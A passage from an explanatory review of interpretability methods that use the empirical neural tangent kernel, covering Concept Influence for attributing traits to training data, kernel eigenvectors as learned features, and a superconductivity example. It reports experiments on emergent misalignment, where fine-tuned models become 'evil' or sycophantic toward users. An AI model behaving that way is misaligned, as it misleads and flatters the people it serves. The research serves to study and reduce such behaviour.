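Kowal and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the query. A single flattering answer is a poor query for finding out why a model flatters its users, because the answer's gradient also depends on its topic and exact wording. They replace the output with a direction v in one layer's activations. The direction can come from a linear probe fitted to separate activations with and without a property, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components that are each rarely active.

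Write a(x) for the layer's activations and g_i for the gradient of the training loss with respect to them. By the chain rule, one training step changes the concept's activation on the query by about

Δ(v · a(x_q)) ≈ −η v^T M g_i

where M is the Jacobian of a at the query times the transposed Jacobian of a at the training example. M is an eNTK block for the layer's activations instead of the logits. The full method, Concept Influence, also inserts an EK-FAC approximation to the inverse Hessian between the two Jacobians, as in an ordinary influence function.

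Kowal and colleagues then derive versions that need less compute. Setting M to the identity leaves −v · g_i, which no longer depends on the query. They argue that this is roughly proportional to the projection difference, v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)), where y is the training answer and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Dropping the a(x, y′) term gives the vector filter, v · a(x, y), which measures how strongly the training text activates the concept.

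The shortcuts discard the information in the kernel. Suppose v = (1, 0), M has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the training example pushes only the second activation up, with g_i = (0, −1). The step then raises the concept by 0.5η because the two activations share parameters, but the score is zero if M is set to the identity.

For their main tests, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths solutions. Another language model scored the results for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy.

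Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced these traits in every setting. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and the shortcuts often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

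On this task, a similarity score would often have been good enough. The vector filter uses no gradients and doesn't measure how training on a text changes the model. Its success suggests that the harmful examples were easy to recognise by their content, and that the task mostly required recognising them. The retraining is good evidence that the selected examples caused the trait, but a lower trait score doesn't by itself show that they did so through the chosen direction. The method also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, because the user has to supply v.

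### Kernel eigenvectors as learned features

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposes that the kernel itself can supply such features. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns one number to every input in a dataset, just as a feature does (for example, 1 if the next word is a verb and 0 otherwise). In the earlier example of two inputs with labels 1 and −1, the kernel matrix is [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Its leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, −1), with eigenvalue 3, and the other is proportional to (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. The leading eigenvector matches the labels, and under squared loss the network would learn that pattern three times as fast as the other.

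If leading eigenvectors do match features, they could make attribution more informative. With eigenvalues μ_k and normalised eigenvectors ψ_k, the kernel between two inputs in the dataset splits into

K(x_q, x_i) = Σ_k μ_k ψ_k(x_q) ψ_k(x_i)

An attribution score could then show which features connect a training example to a query, but the result would depend on the type of score. Lin notes that the inverse Hessian in an influence function suppresses the leading directions. In the linearised model, it changes the weight of each direction from its eigenvalue μ_k to μ_k/(μ_k + λ). With λ = 1, directions with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 have weights of 0.99 and 0.5.

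The first test of the idea used a toy model of superposition, a small network that must store 50 features in fewer than 50 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply at two points, one matching the number of features the network could reconstruct and the other matching the total number of features. The leading eigenvectors also lined up with the true features, as measured by cosine similarity. But this alignment required rescaling the Jacobian by a power of each feature's importance, which was known only because the experimenter had set it.

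The next test used addition modulo 29. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 28 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by 29. Researchers already know that small networks solve this by representing the numbers as waves, cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29) for various frequencies k, and combining these into waves in a + b. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. It learned the training pairs first and suddenly began to solve new ones only later, between about epochs 75 and 100, a delayed jump known as grokking.

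The trained kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. Each group is the right size for two families of waves, since a family has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies. Lin scored how well a group matched a family by summing the squared inner products between the group's eigenvectors and the family's waves, so a perfect score is 28. The first group scored 27.54 on the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 on the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 ≈ 1.86 expected by chance with 841 input pairs.

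These matches are very close, but only the second reflects something the network learned. The first group was present before training because the kernel contains the factor x · x′. This factor is zero unless two inputs share the same a or the same b, which makes waves in a and b natural eigenvectors whatever the network has learned. The second group's match with the waves in a + b started low and rose during training, fastest around the start of grokking.

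Lin then trained a one-layer Transformer on the same problem. This kind of network uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed, and the one described used two. The leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched the waves at those frequencies with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, while random vectors scored at most 0.16.

For some of these layers, a simpler method, principal component analysis of the activations, would have found the same thing. Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the final weight matrix is the inner product of the activations that enter it, so the kernel's eigenvectors are the principal components of those activations, computed without subtracting the mean. The same is true of the layer that writes the results of the hidden units, for any one output. The kernel adds information only where the gradients also vary between inputs, as they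 do in earlier layers and deeper networks.

That makes the language-model experiment the more important test. Lin used Gemma-3-270M and 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from simple children's stories. The eNTK over the model's 262,144 tokens would have 268 million rows. Lin avoided building it by working with the 640 activations just before the output and using an iterative method that needs only products of the kernel with vectors. This gave the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix in each of the model's 18 layers.

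The known features were 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb, which a parser labelled. For each property, Lin chose the best-matching eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Lin compared the eigenvectors with the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer.

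The eigenvectors scored higher than the principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, but usually not by much. The average advantage was about 0.03. They scored 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 for plurals. The exception was third-person words, where they scored 0.841 against 0.859. The principal components came from the main stream of activations after each layer, whereas the kernel also depends on the hidden units inside the layer. A comparison with the principal components of those hidden units would show how much of the advantage comes from the gradients.

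Recovering known features is also much easier than discovering unknown ones. With 25 eigenvectors in each of 18 layers, there were 450 candidates for each property, and the labels determined which one to report. Someone without labels would have to work out which of the 450 are meaningful and what they represent. In the addition networks, the drops in the eigenvalues show how many features to expect, but identifying them as waves depended on knowing the algorithm. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can also mix freely with one another, so a single eigenvector need not correspond to a single feature.

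Lin tries to interpret the eigenvectors without labels by listing the passages that score highest on each. One eigenvector in layer 16 could represent infinitives, or it could represent the few words that usually precede them. All 20 passages listed for it come just before a verb such as "play" or "sleep", but 15 of them end in "to", and the other five end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can".

Lin describes the results as correlational because no experiment has changed a network along one of these eigenvectors to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. No one has used the eigenvectors to trace a feature to the training examples that produced it either, which attribution would need. Lin suggests this as a possible use because the match with the addition waves grew fastest near the start of grokking.

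### A trained kernel for superconducting materials

Researchers can also use scientific data to test what a kernel has learned, because they know independently how the examples relate. In the study of superconducting materials mentioned earlier, the trained network's kernel predicted temperatures almost as well as the network did, and far better than the kernel from before training. The trained kernel, which gives a similarity score for any two materials, therefore contains most of what the network learned about them.

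A physicist could compare those similarities with chemical families or crystal structures. If they matched, that would be evidence that the network had learned something real about materials, but again something already known. A grouping that no existing classification contains would be more interesting. Testing it would require measuring new materials, since the network's accuracy on known ones can't show whether the grouping is real.
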